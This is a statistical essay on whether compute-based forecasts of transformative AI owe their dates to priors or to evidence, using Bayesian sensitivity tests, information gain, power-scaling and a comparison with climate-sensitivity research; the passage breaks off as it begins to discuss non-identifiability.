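# Testing whether compute-based AI timeline forecasts are driven by priors or by evidence

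## What goes into a compute-based forecast, and which parts are prior?

A compute-based forecast estimates when some level of AI will arrive by comparing the computation needed to train such a system with the computation developers will be able to afford in each coming year. The usual target is transformative AI, meaning AI that affects the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some modelers instead forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any cognitive task about as well as a human professional.

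*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) traces compute-based forecasting to 1970, when the statistician I. J. Good projected an "intelligent machine" for 1993, give or take ten years. He started from an estimate that the human brain has about 10^12 neurons and assumed that electronic components would keep shrinking as they had before. The version now debated began with Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report from the foundation Open Philanthropy. The report, usually called Bio Anchors, gave a median date of about 2052 for transformative AI.

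No one has trained a transformative AI system, so no one has observed how much computation the training takes. Modelers represent the unknown amount with a probability distribution, which can be extremely wide. In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Barnett noted that Cotra's distribution gave non-negligible probability to everything from 10^24 to 10^50 arithmetic operations. This raises the suspicion that the forecast date only restates the modeler's initial guess about computation.

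### From computation to a date

Compute-based forecasts measure computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP. Because the numbers are so large, modelers work in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, 10^26 FLOP is three orders of magnitude more than 10^23.

Raw FLOP counts understate progress because better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations. *GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025), a model of the economics of automation, cites studies in which the computation needed to reach a fixed benchmark accuracy halves roughly every 9 to 16 months. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying training computation by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year from 2020 on, a training run of 10^26 FLOP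 in 2025 would count as about 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP in 2020 terms.

Once the requirement and the supply are in the same units, the date follows:

years to arrival = (log10 of the requirement − log10 of today's effective compute) / growth in orders of magnitude a year

Suppose the requirement is 10^35 FLOP and the largest run so far amounts to 10^23. The gap is twelve orders of magnitude, and dividing it by a growth rate of one order of magnitude a year gives twelve years. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives about the same gap for the original forecast and calls this last step "simple division".

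The growth figure combines growth in spending on the largest training run, computation per dollar, the length of the run and algorithmic efficiency. These factors multiply, so their growth rates add on a logarithmic scale. The retrospective uses figures from Epoch AI's data: a 3.6-fold yearly increase in physical computation and a threefold yearly gain from algorithms. Together these give growth of about 10.7-fold, or 1.03 orders of magnitude, a year. At that pace, each extra order of magnitude in the compute requirement delays arrival by about a year. At the slower pace Cotra had assumed, about 0.56 orders of magnitude a year, the delay is 1.8 years.

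A real forecast runs this calculation for every possible requirement. The probability of arrival by a given year is the probability that the requirement is no greater than that year's effective compute. Barnett objected that Cotra entered the growth inputs as single numbers, so her uncertainty about them did not affect the final answer. In such a model, the spread in the dates can come only from uncertainty about the requirement.

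Today's effective compute is also an estimate. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited public records up to August 2026 and found no training compute figure for 19 of the 27 closed systems in its sample, including every closed release from 2026. The sample doesn't cover every system, but the missing figures include those for the newest systems, which are the ones a forecaster needs. Still, at recent growth rates, an error of one order of magnitude in today's compute moves the forecast date by about a year, while the compute requirement may be uncertain by ten orders of magnitude or more.

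### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise probabilities in light of evidence, and here the unknown is the compute requirement. The prior is the distribution a modeler assigns to the requirement before applying the evidence under discussion. The likelihood is how probable that evidence would be for each possible value of the requirement. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood at each value, then rescaling so that the total is 100 percent, gives the revised distribution, called the posterior.

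Suppose a modeler thinks transformative AI requires 10^24, 10^28, 10^32 or 10^36 FLOP and gives each value a probability of 25 percent. Developers then complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, and it doesn't produce transformative AI. If the requirement were 10^24, the probability of failure might be 10 percent, since the developers could have made mistakes with the data or the design. If the requirement were any of the higher values, failure would be certain. Multiplying each prior probability by the probability of failure gives 2.5 percent for the lowest value and 25 percent for each of the others. After rescaling, the lowest has about 3 percent and the others about 32 percent each. The run nearly eliminates the lowest value, but the other three are still as likely as one another, as they were in the prior.

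Cotra made a rough update of this kind. Some of her starting distributions gave sizeable probability to amounts of computation that companies could already afford. She argued that if so little were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative system, or at least one with a massive economic impact. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II, had used about 10^23 FLOP and cost around a million dollars. She therefore set the probability of any requirement below 10^23 to roughly zero, left probabilities above 10^27 unchanged, and made gradually smaller reductions in between. This removed about 30 percent of the probability from a hypothesis that scales up from the computation a human brain performs during childhood. It removed about 10 percent from one that assumes a roughly brain-sized network trained on short tasks, and less than 5 percent from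 each of the others.

### Four kinds of input

So most of the distribution did not come from the record of past training runs. Sorting a model's inputs by what supports them helps show its sources.

Some inputs to a compute-based forecast, including chip prices, algorithmic efficiency and spending on training, are measured trends that other people can check. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, cites estimates that computation per dollar doubles every 2.5 years and that algorithmic efficiency on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, doubles every 10 to 16 months. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, credit compute trends, capital investment and scaling laws (regularities that link performance to computation) with predictive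 signal. Extrapolating these trends requires judgement, and forecasters differ. Cotra assumed that chip price-performance would double about every 2.5 years for fifty years. Barnett pointed to an estimate of 3.5 years for the preceding decade and expected the pace to stay there or slow down.

Other inputs are measurements of one thing applied by analogy to another. Cotra's central estimate for the human brain is about 10^15 FLOP per second. She adds one order of magnitude to allow for the state of 2020 architectures, then uses the proportions of existing neural networks to estimate the system's number of parameters (adjustable weights). A formula based on machine-learning experiments converts the number of parameters into an amount of training data, which gives the total training compute. But one term in the formula, the effective horizon, has no measured value. It is roughly how much experience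 a system needs before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it. Cotra found every value from one second to several years plausible and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median estimate of the compute required ranges from about 10^31 to about 10^38 FLOP, depending on the value chosen.

Other inputs are elicited judgements, numbers that someone supplies on reflection or that a research group gets by polling its own staff. Cotra's weights on her hypotheses are an example, and she describes them as "dependent on intuitive priors that may differ from person to person". Even where she had a calculation, it did not determine the weight. Removing 30 percent of a hypothesis's probability cuts its credibility by a factor of about 1.4, but in weighting the childhood hypothesis she cites almost a factor of 2 and settles on 5 percent.

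Outside forecasters have not supplied a replacement for Cotra's distribution of training compute requirements. Superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave figures for hardware costs, spending and algorithmic efficiency, but according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, the tournament produced no forecast of the requirement distribution. Later modelers largely inherited Cotra's. Davidson built on her training requirements, and *GATE* takes its default of 10^36.5 FLOP, in a range from 10^33 to 10^41, from her report. Agreement among the three models about the requirement therefore comes mostly from her original judgement.

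Finally, structural assumptions determine the form of the calculation. The largest is that enough compute would be sufficient to produce transformative AI. Epoch AI, in a visual guide to Bio Anchors, describes the framework as treating compute as a key bottleneck, and therefore as a proxy for when transformative AI will arrive. Modelers can reserve some probability for the possibility that compute is not enough or that the requirement is far larger than expected. Davidson mentions a "no amount would be enough" bucket, and Cotra put about 10 percent on a requirement larger than any of her hypotheses predicted, in which case she assumed no transformative AI this century. How much probability to reserve is another judgement. Epoch AI also concedes that effective compute reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension and that its own model omits the availability and quality of data. Widening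 the prior over the compute requirement does not correct a structural mistake, because the mistake would be in the equation.

### Where the prior ends and the evidence begins

The brain estimate is the hard case because it is data about brains, and using it as evidence about AI training takes judgement. The modeler has to assume that an artificial network would need computation on a brain's scale to do comparable work, and that training compute depends on the network's size in a particular way. In Bayesian terms, the modeler needs a likelihood, which here means the probability that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second if the training requirement is 10^30 FLOP, and the probability if it is 10^40. Engineers could begin to estimate these probabilities from experience if they had built many transformative systems by different methods and recorded the compute used to train each one. They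 have built none, so the modeler has to supply the likelihood by judgement as well.

The accusation that a forecast is "all prior", like any claim about how far evidence moved a prior, means little until someone specifies what counts as evidence. Two analysts could reach the same distribution, and forecast the same year, while disagreeing about how much the evidence contributed. One starts from near-total ignorance, with a prior spread evenly from 10^20 to 10^50 FLOP, and counts the brain estimate as evidence, so she concludes that evidence moved her forecast a lot. The other includes the brain analogy in his prior and counts only the failure of past training runs as evidence, so he concludes that evidence hardly moved his.

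Measured trends have the same problem to a lesser degree. Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress relied mainly on a study of six image classifiers from 2012 to 2019, according to passages quoted in the 2026 retrospective. The study found that the computation needed to match the oldest classifier had halved about every 16 months. She assumed a longer halving time for transformative AI, partly because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not yet for a transformative task, and she warned that the adjustment left "massive room for judgment". Her estimate therefore combines evidence about classifiers with her own judgment about how it applies to transformative AI.

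Records that pair training computation with what systems can do would be more direct evidence about the requirement, but they are scarce. Costa found only seven systems in his sample with both a computation estimate and a time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system completes at a given success rate, here 50 percent. One can fit a line to seven points, but Costa declines to treat it as a stable law because algorithms, data and testing methods changed along with the computation.

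### Three claims inside one charge

Barnett doubted that Cotra's arguments should reduce anyone's uncertainty about AI timelines by much. Before 2020 he had thought AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and after reading the report he still did. The blogger Nostalgebraist had a different complaint, which *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* summarises as the model being a wrapper for the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running improvement in chips, will continue. The reply there is that every forecast has background assumptions, and that working out a date from them is useful all the same. That seems fair as far as it goes, but it does not address how much the date owes to the requirement prior. On that point the charge contains three claims:

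1. The date changes a lot when the prior changes.
2. The evidence barely moves the prior.
3. The evidence could not tell rival priors apart.

These questions need different tests. To check whether the date depends on the prior, a modeler recomputes it with a different prior. To check whether the evidence changed the forecast, she compares the prior with the posterior. To check whether the evidence could separate rival hypotheses, she asks how probable each one made the evidence before it was observed. If those probabilities are nearly equal, the evidence favours none of them. Sarma and colleagues call for transparent sensitivity analyses of compute-centric models, which is sound advice, but varying the prior to see how the date changes answers only the first question.

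One of the claims can apply to a forecast when another does not. For example, if effective compute grew by five orders of magnitude a year, two modelers whose estimates of the compute required differed by ten orders of magnitude would disagree by only two years on the arrival date, even if evidence had never changed either estimate.

A prior that barely changes in response to evidence may have been right so far. For example, a modeler might have put all her probability above 10^28 FLOP before the 10^26 run in the invented case failed. The failure would not change her forecast, because she had given it a 100 percent chance. It would count heavily against a rival who had put 90 percent on 10^24 and 10 percent on higher values, because with the same likelihoods as before, he had given the failure a 19 percent chance.

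The opposite combination, a large update that doesn't help choose between priors, is more awkward for forecasters. Suppose two modelers each put half their probability on 10^24 FLOP, but one puts the other half on 10^28 and the other puts it on 10^36. The failed run cuts the probability of 10^24 from 50 percent to about 9 percent for both. Yet both had given the failure the same 55 percent chance, so it offers no reason to prefer either prior. If compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, the amounts they now think most likely will be reached eight years apart.

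## What happens to the forecast when the prior is made wider or narrower?

The claim that the date changes a lot when the prior changes is the easiest of the three to check. A modeler reruns the calculation with a wider or narrower prior over the compute requirement and compares the dates. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis. The lecture notes *Topics in statistical data analysis for high-energy physics* (2010) describe it as an important part of any Bayesian calculation, because a result should be useful to scientists who don't share the analyst's prior beliefs.

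For a compute-based forecast, the test has four steps:

1. Fix the data: today's effective compute, its growth rate, and the likelihood of non-arrival, which is the observation that the training runs made so far have not produced transformative AI.
2. Choose what stays fixed as the prior widens, such as its median or one of its bounds.
3. Recompute the posterior for each width.
4. Report the median date and the probability of arrival in the near term separately.

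Suppose effective compute stands at 10^26 FLOP and grows by one order of magnitude a year. Suppose also that transformative AI would already exist if it required 10^26 FLOP or less, so its absence rules those values out. These inputs are simple illustrations, not estimates.

### A prior with two bounds

A log-uniform prior gives every order of magnitude between two bounds the same probability. If the bounds are 10^22 and 10^36 FLOP, the prior covers fourteen orders of magnitude. Non-arrival rules out the four below 10^26, and after rescaling the other ten have a 10 percent chance each. Effective compute passes through one of them every year, so the chance of arrival within five years is 50 percent and the median wait is five years. For an upper bound of 10^U, with U at least 31:

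median wait = (U − 26) / 2 years

chance within five years = 5 / (U − 26)

| Bounds of the prior (FLOP) | Share of the prior that non-arrival rules out | Median wait | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 to 10^36 | 29% | 5 years | 50% |
| 10^12 to 10^36 | 58% | 5 years | 50% |
| 10^22 to 10^46 | 17% | 10 years | 25% |
| 10^12 to 10^46 | 41% | 10 years | 25% |

Lowering the prior's lower bound from 10^22 to 10^12 makes the prior much wider but does not change the forecast. The evidence rules out more of the wider prior, which raises the information gain (a measure of how far evidence moves a distribution), but the same values remain, with the same relative probabilities.

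The upper bound, by contrast, adds half a year to the median wait for every extra order of magnitude. Non-arrival can't help a modeler choose the bound, since every requirement above 10^26 FLOP is equally consistent with it. The forecast depends on effective compute and its growth, which she can try to measure, and on the upper bound, which she picked. For a prior of this form, the critics are right that the date is a restated assumption.

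Raising the upper bound widens the prior but also raises its median. When U goes from 36 to 46, with the lower bound at 10^22, the median moves from 10^29 to 10^34 FLOP, so some of the delay comes from the higher median and not from the extra width. To isolate the effect of width, the modeler has to widen the prior in both directions around a fixed median.

### A bell-shaped prior

A lognormal prior, under which the logarithm of the requirement follows a bell curve, makes this easy. Its width is its standard deviation, here measured in orders of magnitude, and about two-thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the median. Let the median be 10^34 FLOP, with the same effective compute and growth as before. In five years effective compute will reach 10^31, so the chance of arrival by then is the probability between 10^26 and 10^31, divided by all the probability above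 10^26. For a standard deviation of s:

chance within five years = [Φ((31 − 34)/s) − Φ((26 − 34)/s)] / [1 − Φ((26 − 34)/s)]

Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations from its centre.

| Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) | Share of the prior that non-arrival rules out | Chance within 5 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | less than 0.01% | 7% | 8.0 years |
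| 4 | 2% | 21% | 8.1 years |
| 8 | 16% | 23% | 9.6 years |
| 16 | 31% | 17% | 14 years |

As the prior widens, the near-term chance rises and then falls because the window from 10^26 to 10^31 lies well below the median. A narrow prior puts almost no probability in that window. Widening it moves some probability from the centre into the window. Widening it further pushes more probability out of the window to below 10^26, where non-arrival rules it out, than it brings in from above. The chance peaks at about 24 percent when the standard deviation is a little over six.

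Widening the prior symmetrically hardly changes the median wait at first, because equal probability spreads above and below the median and non-arrival rules out almost none of the prior. Once a sizeable share of the prior lies below 10^26, non-arrival removes probability only from the lower side, which raises the median of what remains. So a modeler who keeps widening her prior out of humility eventually gets a later forecast, even though she had no reason to think the requirement was higher.

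A test that reports only one number can therefore mislead. Raising the prior's standard deviation from 2 to 4 delays the median by about a month, so the forecast looks robust, but it triples the chance of arrival within five years. Conversely, standard deviations of 4 and 11 both put that chance at 21 percent, but the median waits are 8.1 and 11.3 years.

The choice of what to hold fixed matters just as much. Suppose a modeler is confident about the low end of the prior but wants to allow for much higher requirements, so she keeps the 10th percentile at about 10^28.9 FLOP and doubles the standard deviation from 4 to 8. The near-term chance falls from 21 to 11 percent, and the median wait grows to 13.6 years. When the median was held fixed instead, the same doubling raised the near-term chance slightly and added only a year and a half to the wait. A full description of the test therefore needs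 to include both the change in width and what was held fixed.

The prior's shape makes less difference here. The log-uniform prior from 10^22 to 10^46 has a median of 10^34 and a standard deviation of 6.9 orders of magnitude. It gives a 25 percent chance of arrival within five years and a median wait of 10 years. A lognormal prior with the same median and standard deviation gives 24 percent and 9.1 years. The two differ more in the far tail. After updating on the fact that arrival hasn't happened yet, the lognormal prior leaves about 5 percent on requirements above 10^46, and the log-uniform prior leaves none.

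### The precedent of climate sensitivity

Climate scientists have argued for two decades about a similar tail in estimates of equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in global temperature if the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles. Frame, Booth and colleagues (2005), in *Constraining climate forecasts*, showed that any probabilistic estimate of climate sensitivity depended critically on the investigators' prior assumptions as well as on observations. With a uniform prior, which treats all values between two bounds as equally likely, their 5–95 percent range reached 11.6°C. In a 2014 correction, they raised that limit to 14.5°C after fixing errors in the likelihood and in the dates of the ocean data, but maintained that their conclusion about priors stood.

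The trouble arose because the observations constrain the strength of climate feedback, which is roughly the reciprocal of sensitivity. Very high sensitivities all correspond to feedback close to zero, so the data can barely distinguish 20°C from 50°C. In *Can we believe in high climate sensitivity?*, Annan and Hargreaves (2006) combined one likelihood, from satellite measurements of the Earth's radiation, with uniform priors that stopped at 10, 20 and 50°C. The upper 95 percent limits differed greatly although the data were identical. With no upper bound, the calculation gave no valid posterior. The log-uniform prior for compute has the same defect, since the forecast has no median date if the prior has no upper bound.

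Annan and Hargreaves then tried priors that they thought an informed person could hold. One, from an earlier survey of climate experts, gave a 5–95 percent range of 1.2–3.6°C. Another had deliberately exaggerated tails, with a 15 percent chance of a sensitivity above 6°C, but it widened the range only to 1.3–4.2°C. To check that this second prior had not fixed the result in advance, they also ran it with invented data that pointed to a sensitivity of about 9°C, and got a range of 6.4–14.3°C.

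The IPCC (2007), the United Nations' panel on climate science, still used uniform priors by default in its review of the observational evidence, often with an upper bound of 10°C. It acknowledged that they favour high sensitivity and that prior assumptions influence the results, and it called testing other priors good practice. Across the studies in its summary, the lower 5 percent limit mostly fell between 1 and 2.2°C, while the upper 95 percent limit ran from 5 to 10°C or more. The prior explained only part of that spread, much of which the IPCC attributed to uncertainty about the forces acting on the climate and the climate's response to them.

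The prior accounted for a large part of some estimates of climate sensitivity. Lewis (2014), in *Paper justifying AR4's use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity*, reworked Frame and colleagues' analysis and found that a uniform prior raised the median by almost 50 percent and the upper 95 percent limit nearly threefold, compared with methods he considers objective. He also compared how two IPCC reports presented the same satellite study. The 2007 report restated the study's results with a uniform prior and gave an upper limit of 14.2°C. The next report added the results on their original basis, with an upper limit of about 3.5°C.

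More evidence, especially about high values of climate sensitivity, reduced the dependence on the prior. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) combined studies of feedback processes, the historical record and the climates of the distant past. The amount of cooling in the last ice age was strong evidence against sensitivities above 4.5°C. The main calculation gave a 66 percent range of 2.6–3.9°C, which stayed within 2.3–4.5°C in tests with other priors and other treatments of uncertainty. The upper 95 percent limit was 4.7°C and reached at most 5.7°C in those tests. According to *How Much Does New Research Inform Us About Existential Climate Risk?*, the tests included a uniform prior on sensitivity, so the kind of prior that had once pushed the limit past 14°C could now raise it by at most 1°C.

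Later researchers could then argue about evidence instead. *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates* reused Sherwood and colleagues' method and code, treated the ice age differently, and obtained lower estimates.

Compute forecasting is in a worse position than climate science was in 2005. Temperature data already constrained the lower end and middle of the range for climate sensitivity, so the prior mattered mostly in the upper tail. In compute forecasting, the fact that the forecast AI has not yet arrived constrains only the lower end of the range for required compute, so the prior affects the median as well as the upper tail. Forecasters also have no evidence, comparable to ice age data in climate science, against a requirement of 10^45 FLOP.

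### Which widths are worth trying?

A change in the forecast means something only if a reasonable person could hold the new prior, because a strange enough prior will change any forecast. Annan and Hargreaves advise testing a range of reasonable choices. They check whether a prior is reasonable by translating it into a plain claim about the world, and the same check works for compute forecasts. Anyone who adopts a uniform prior from 0 to 20°C, for example, believes before seeing the data that there is a 70 percent chance of a climate sensitivity above 6°C, even though the prior may look like an admission of ignorance. They knew of no body of scientific opinion that had ever held this view.

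The same translation counts against the widest lognormal prior in the table. With a standard deviation of 16, it gives a 16 percent chance that transformative AI needs less than 10^18 FLOP and another 16 percent chance that it needs more than 10^50. On Cotra's central estimate, a human brain performs 10^18 FLOP in about 17 minutes. Showing that this prior delays the median date by six years therefore means little unless the critic is willing to defend those probabilities. The narrowest prior gives too little probability to high requirements. It leaves about 2 percent for those above 10^38 FLOP, although Cotra's median estimate ranges from 10^31 to 10^38 depending on the effective horizon alone.

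Standard deviations from 4 to 8 are easier to defend. Within that range, the near-term chance stays between 21 and 24 percent and the median wait between 8.1 and 9.6 years, so this invented forecast would pass a test that varied only the prior's width. It would still depend heavily on the prior's median. With a standard deviation of 4, moving the median down to 10^30 raises the near-term chance to 52 percent and shortens the median wait to 4.8 years. Moving it up to 10^38 lowers the chance to 4 percent and lengthens the wait to 12 years.

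Choosing the comparison prior by an automatic rule is risky. For parameters that could lie anywhere across many orders of magnitude, *Another Look at Confidence Intervals* (2014) suggests comparing a log-uniform prior with one that is uniform in the quantity itself. For the compute requirement, a prior uniform in FLOP up to 10^36 puts 90 percent of its probability between 10^35 and 10^36. The chance of arrival within five years then drops from 50 percent to about one in 100,000. This drop mainly shows that a prior uniform in FLOP is a bad description of anyone's uncertainty. Annan made the same complaint about temperature in his blog post *comment on frame et al* (2006), pointing out that a uniform prior makes a value between 10 and 20 ten times as likely as one between 2.5 and 3.5.

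Lewis proposes a "noninformative" prior, whose shape is set by how informative the data are at each possible value rather than by the analyst. For climate sensitivity, this prior falls so steeply that he expects most climate scientists to call it ridiculous, yet it gives nearly the same answer as a method that uses no prior. The approach does not help when the evidence is that the forecast AI has not yet arrived, because that evidence gives no basis for deriving the prior's shape above 10^26 FLOP.

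People therefore have to choose which alternative priors to test, and whoever chooses, there is a drawback. A modeler can pick alternatives that barely change her result, and a critic can pick ones that change it a lot. Experts may repeat the prevailing view, which is Lewis's objection to expert priors in climate science. They may also have already seen the evidence, in which case the calculation counts it twice. Annan and Hargreaves addressed the double counting by updating an expert survey with a satellite analysis published more than ten years later. Compute forecasters could similarly take a prior that someone wrote down before a given set of training runs and update it on those runs.

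A forecaster can also use a set of priors instead of one. Curry (2011), in *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity*, argued that ignorance about the climate was too deep for any single probability distribution and recommended methods that work with ranges of probability. *Robust Bayesian uncertainty analysis of climate system properties* (2007) did this within Bayesian statistics by updating every prior in a set and reporting the highest and lowest resulting probability that climate sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C. For the invented forecast, a set of priors with medians from 10^30 to 10^38 FLOP and standard deviations from 4 to 8 gives a 4 to 52 percent chance of arrival within five years. Someone still has to choose the set, but a reader who disagrees with it can see which priors to add or remove.

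## How can one measure how far evidence has moved the prior?

To find out whether evidence has changed the prior, a modeler can compare the prior with the posterior, either by plotting both distributions on the same axes or by computing a number that summarises the difference. Rerunning the forecast with other priors shows how much the date depends on the choice of prior.

### Curves and summary numbers

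If the prior and posterior curves coincide, the evidence has not moved the prior. Cumulative curves suit this comparison best because their height at a given year's effective compute is the probability of arrival by that year. The gap between them at that point is therefore the change in the forecast.

Contraction is the share of the prior's variance that the evidence removes, where variance is the square of the standard deviation:

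contraction = 1 − (posterior variance / prior variance)

Schad, Betancourt and Vasishth (2019), in *Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science*, take a contraction near 1 to mean that the data were informative and one near 0 to mean that the researcher learned little. *From Mice to Trains* (2026), a paper on statistical inference from networks, takes a contraction near 0 to mean only that the variance hardly changed. This narrower reading is safer. Suppose a modeler puts 75 percent on a requirement of 10^24 FLOP and 25 percent on 10^36. A run of 10^26 FLOP then fails, which had a 10 percent chance if 10^24 was enough. Her probabilities become 23 and 77 percent, so the requirement she considers most likely has risen by twelve orders of magnitude, yet the contraction is only 0.05. If she had started with 90 percent on 10^24, the failure would have nearly tripled the variance,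 and the contraction would be about −1.8.

Information gain picks up both kinds of change. Its formal name is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior:

information gain = ∫ posterior(x) × log2[posterior(x) / prior(x)] dx

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of the requirement, and the result is in bits. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical. Ruling out half of a prior's probability and scaling up the rest proportionally gives one bit. In the example with 75 percent on 10^24, the gain is 0.85 bits.

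### Evidence that points to a value

Suppose a modeler's prior for the logarithm of the requirement is a bell curve with a mean of 36 and a standard deviation of 4. She then obtains an estimate that points to 30, and she judges that its error also has a standard deviation of 4. The posterior is another bell curve, and its mean is a weighted average of 36 and 30:

weight on the data = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

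The weight on the data is 16/32, or 0.5, so the posterior mean is 33. The variance falls from 16 to 8, so the contraction is also 0.5. The two are always equal in this model, so a contraction of 0.5 means the forecast has moved halfway from the prior to the evidence.

If the prior's standard deviation is 8 instead, the weight on the data rises to 64/80, or 0.8, the posterior mean falls to 31.2, and the contraction is 0.8. The same evidence removes a larger share of the uncertainty because the modeler claimed to be more uncertain at the start.

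The error assigned to the evidence matters just as much. With the original prior, an error of 2 gives a weight of 0.8 and a posterior mean of 31.2, while an error of 8 gives a weight of 0.2 and a posterior mean of 34.8. At one order of magnitude a year, those means are 3.6 years apart. If the evidence is the brain analogy, its error is another judgement, and a modeler who declares the analogy reliable gets a high contraction. So anyone who cites a contraction of 0.8 as proof that evidence drives a forecast has to explain where the error came from.

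Contraction in this model also doesn't depend on the value of the estimate. It would be 0.5 whether the estimate was 36, the centre of the prior, or 20. The information gain, however, would be about 0.1 bits for an estimate of 36, 0.5 bits for 30 and 3 bits for 20.

### Evidence that only rules values out

Non-arrival does not point to any value. It only removes requirements that past training runs have already met, which gives information gain a simple form:

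information gain = log2(1 / share of the prior that survives)

With the log-uniform prior from 10^22 to 10^36 FLOP and effective compute at 10^26, ten of the fourteen orders of magnitude remain, so the information gain is log2(14/10), or 0.49 bits. If the modeler reduces the lower bound to 10^16, ten of twenty remain and the gain rises to 1 bit, but no forecast date changes, as in the width test.

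The table gives both measures for several priors, with effective compute growing by one order of magnitude a year.

| Prior for the requirement (FLOP) | Contraction | Information gain | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, 10^22 to 10^36 | 0.49 | 0.49 bits | 5 years |
| Log-uniform, 10^16 to 10^36 | 0.75 | 1.00 bits | 5 years |
| Log-uniform, 10^22 to 10^46 | 0.31 | 0.26 bits | 10 years |
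| Lognormal, median 10^34, standard deviation 4 | 0.11 | 0.03 bits | 8.1 years |
| Lognormal, median 10^34, standard deviation 16 | 0.51 | 0.53 bits | 14 years |

Neither measure is a reliable guide to the forecast date. The widest lognormal prior and the log-uniform prior from 10^22 to 10^36 score almost the same on both measures, but their median waits differ by nine years.

A large move away from the prior can come from ruling out values that nobody believed. The log-uniform prior that starts at 10^16 gives a 30 percent chance that transformative AI needs less than 10^22 FLOP, which is well below what GPT-3 took. No forecaster defends that, so a modeler gets no credit for learning that it's false. She could make the information gain as large as she liked by lowering the prior's lower bound further. Comparing prior with posterior therefore can't replace the test of varying the prior's width,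 because a forecast can show a large information gain even when its date comes from an upper bound that someone picked.

Another weakness of contraction is that it depends on the units. The figures above measure variance in orders of magnitude. If the modeler uses plain FLOP, the highest requirements account for nearly all of the variance, and ruling out the low ones makes the highest more probable, which increases the variance. The contraction for the prior from 10^22 to 10^36 is then −0.36 instead of 0.49. The information gain is 0.49 bits in either unit.

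### Power-scaling

Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, developed a test that strengthens or weakens the prior and the likelihood separately. The analyst raises one of them to a power α close to 1, leaves the other alone, and recomputes the posterior:

posterior with scaled prior ∝ prior^α × likelihood

posterior with scaled likelihood ∝ prior × likelihood^α

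A power above 1 strengthens the part it applies to, and a power below 1 weakens it. Raising the likelihood to a power of 2 is roughly equivalent to having twice as many independent observations. Raising a bell curve to the power α keeps its centre fixed and multiplies its standard deviation by α^(−1/2).

In the earlier bell-curve example, the prior is centered on 36, the evidence on 30, and both standard deviations are 4, so the posterior mean is 33. Raising the prior to a power of 2 cuts its standard deviation to 2.8 and moves the posterior mean to 34, while a power of one half moves it to 32. Raising the likelihood to a power of 2 instead moves the posterior mean to 32, and a power of one half moves it to 34.

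Kallioinen and colleagues measure the distance between the original and the altered posterior and treat a score of 0.05 or more as a sign of sensitivity. For a bell curve, the score reaches 0.05 when doubling α moves the mean by about 0.3 standard deviations. In the example the mean moves by 0.35, so the posterior is somewhat sensitive to both the prior and the likelihood. They interpret sensitivity to both as disagreement between the prior and the data. Sensitivity to the likelihood alone means the data dominate, which is what analysts who use default priors hope to find. Sensitivity mainly to the prior means the data are weak.

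Their illustration of weak data resembles non-arrival. A researcher expects a rare event to occur about once in 1,000 cases, collects 100 cases from a new population, and finds no events. Because all the observations have the same outcome, the prior directly affects the estimate. The training runs so far also share one outcome. For the lognormal prior with a median of 10^34 and a standard deviation of 4, power-scaling gives the right diagnosis. Raising the prior to a power of 2 lowers the chance of arrival within five years from 21 to 14 percent, and raising it to a power of one half increases the chance to 24 percent. Scaling the likelihood changes nothing, because the probability of non-arrival is either 0 or 1 at every requirement, and raising 0 or 1 to a power leaves it unchanged.

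With a log-uniform prior, however, the method detects no problem. The prior's density is the same at every order of magnitude between the bounds and zero outside them, so raising it to a power and rescaling it gives the original density. The likelihood doesn't change either, so the posterior is identical for every α. Yet moving the upper bound from 10^36 to 10^46 doubles the median wait. Kallioinen and colleagues note that power-scaling has no effect on flat priors and never extends a prior beyond its original bounds. They also set aside cases in which scaling neither the prior nor the likelihood changes the posterior, because they expect the analyst to notice trouble when fitting the model. A compute forecaster would notice none, because the calculation is simple enough to do by hand.

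The result also depends on the units. If a prior is flat per order of magnitude, its density per FLOP is inversely proportional to the requirement. Raising that density to the power 1.1 cuts the median wait from 5 to 2.6 years, and raising it to the power 0.9 lengthens the wait to 7.4. The same prior therefore looks perfectly robust when the test uses orders of magnitude and fragile when it uses FLOP. Neither version tests the upper bound.

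Even for bell-shaped priors, power-scaling changes the width and keeps the centre fixed. It cannot directly move the median of the requirement, which had the larger effect on the invented forecast in the previous section. Kallioinen and colleagues warn that when the method flags no problem, this shows only that the posterior is insensitive to this one kind of change. They also warn analysts against adjusting priors until the method stops flagging them. The method is mainly for catching accidents, such as a software default that turns out to be too narrow. A modeler usually chooses a requirement prior deliberately, so a flag is a reason to defend the choice, but not necessarily to change it.

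### Priors that the record cannot tell apart

Behind all these results is a property that statisticians call non-identifiability: different values of an unknown quantity give the observed data the same probability. Bayes' rule for two possible requirements, A and B, shows what follows:

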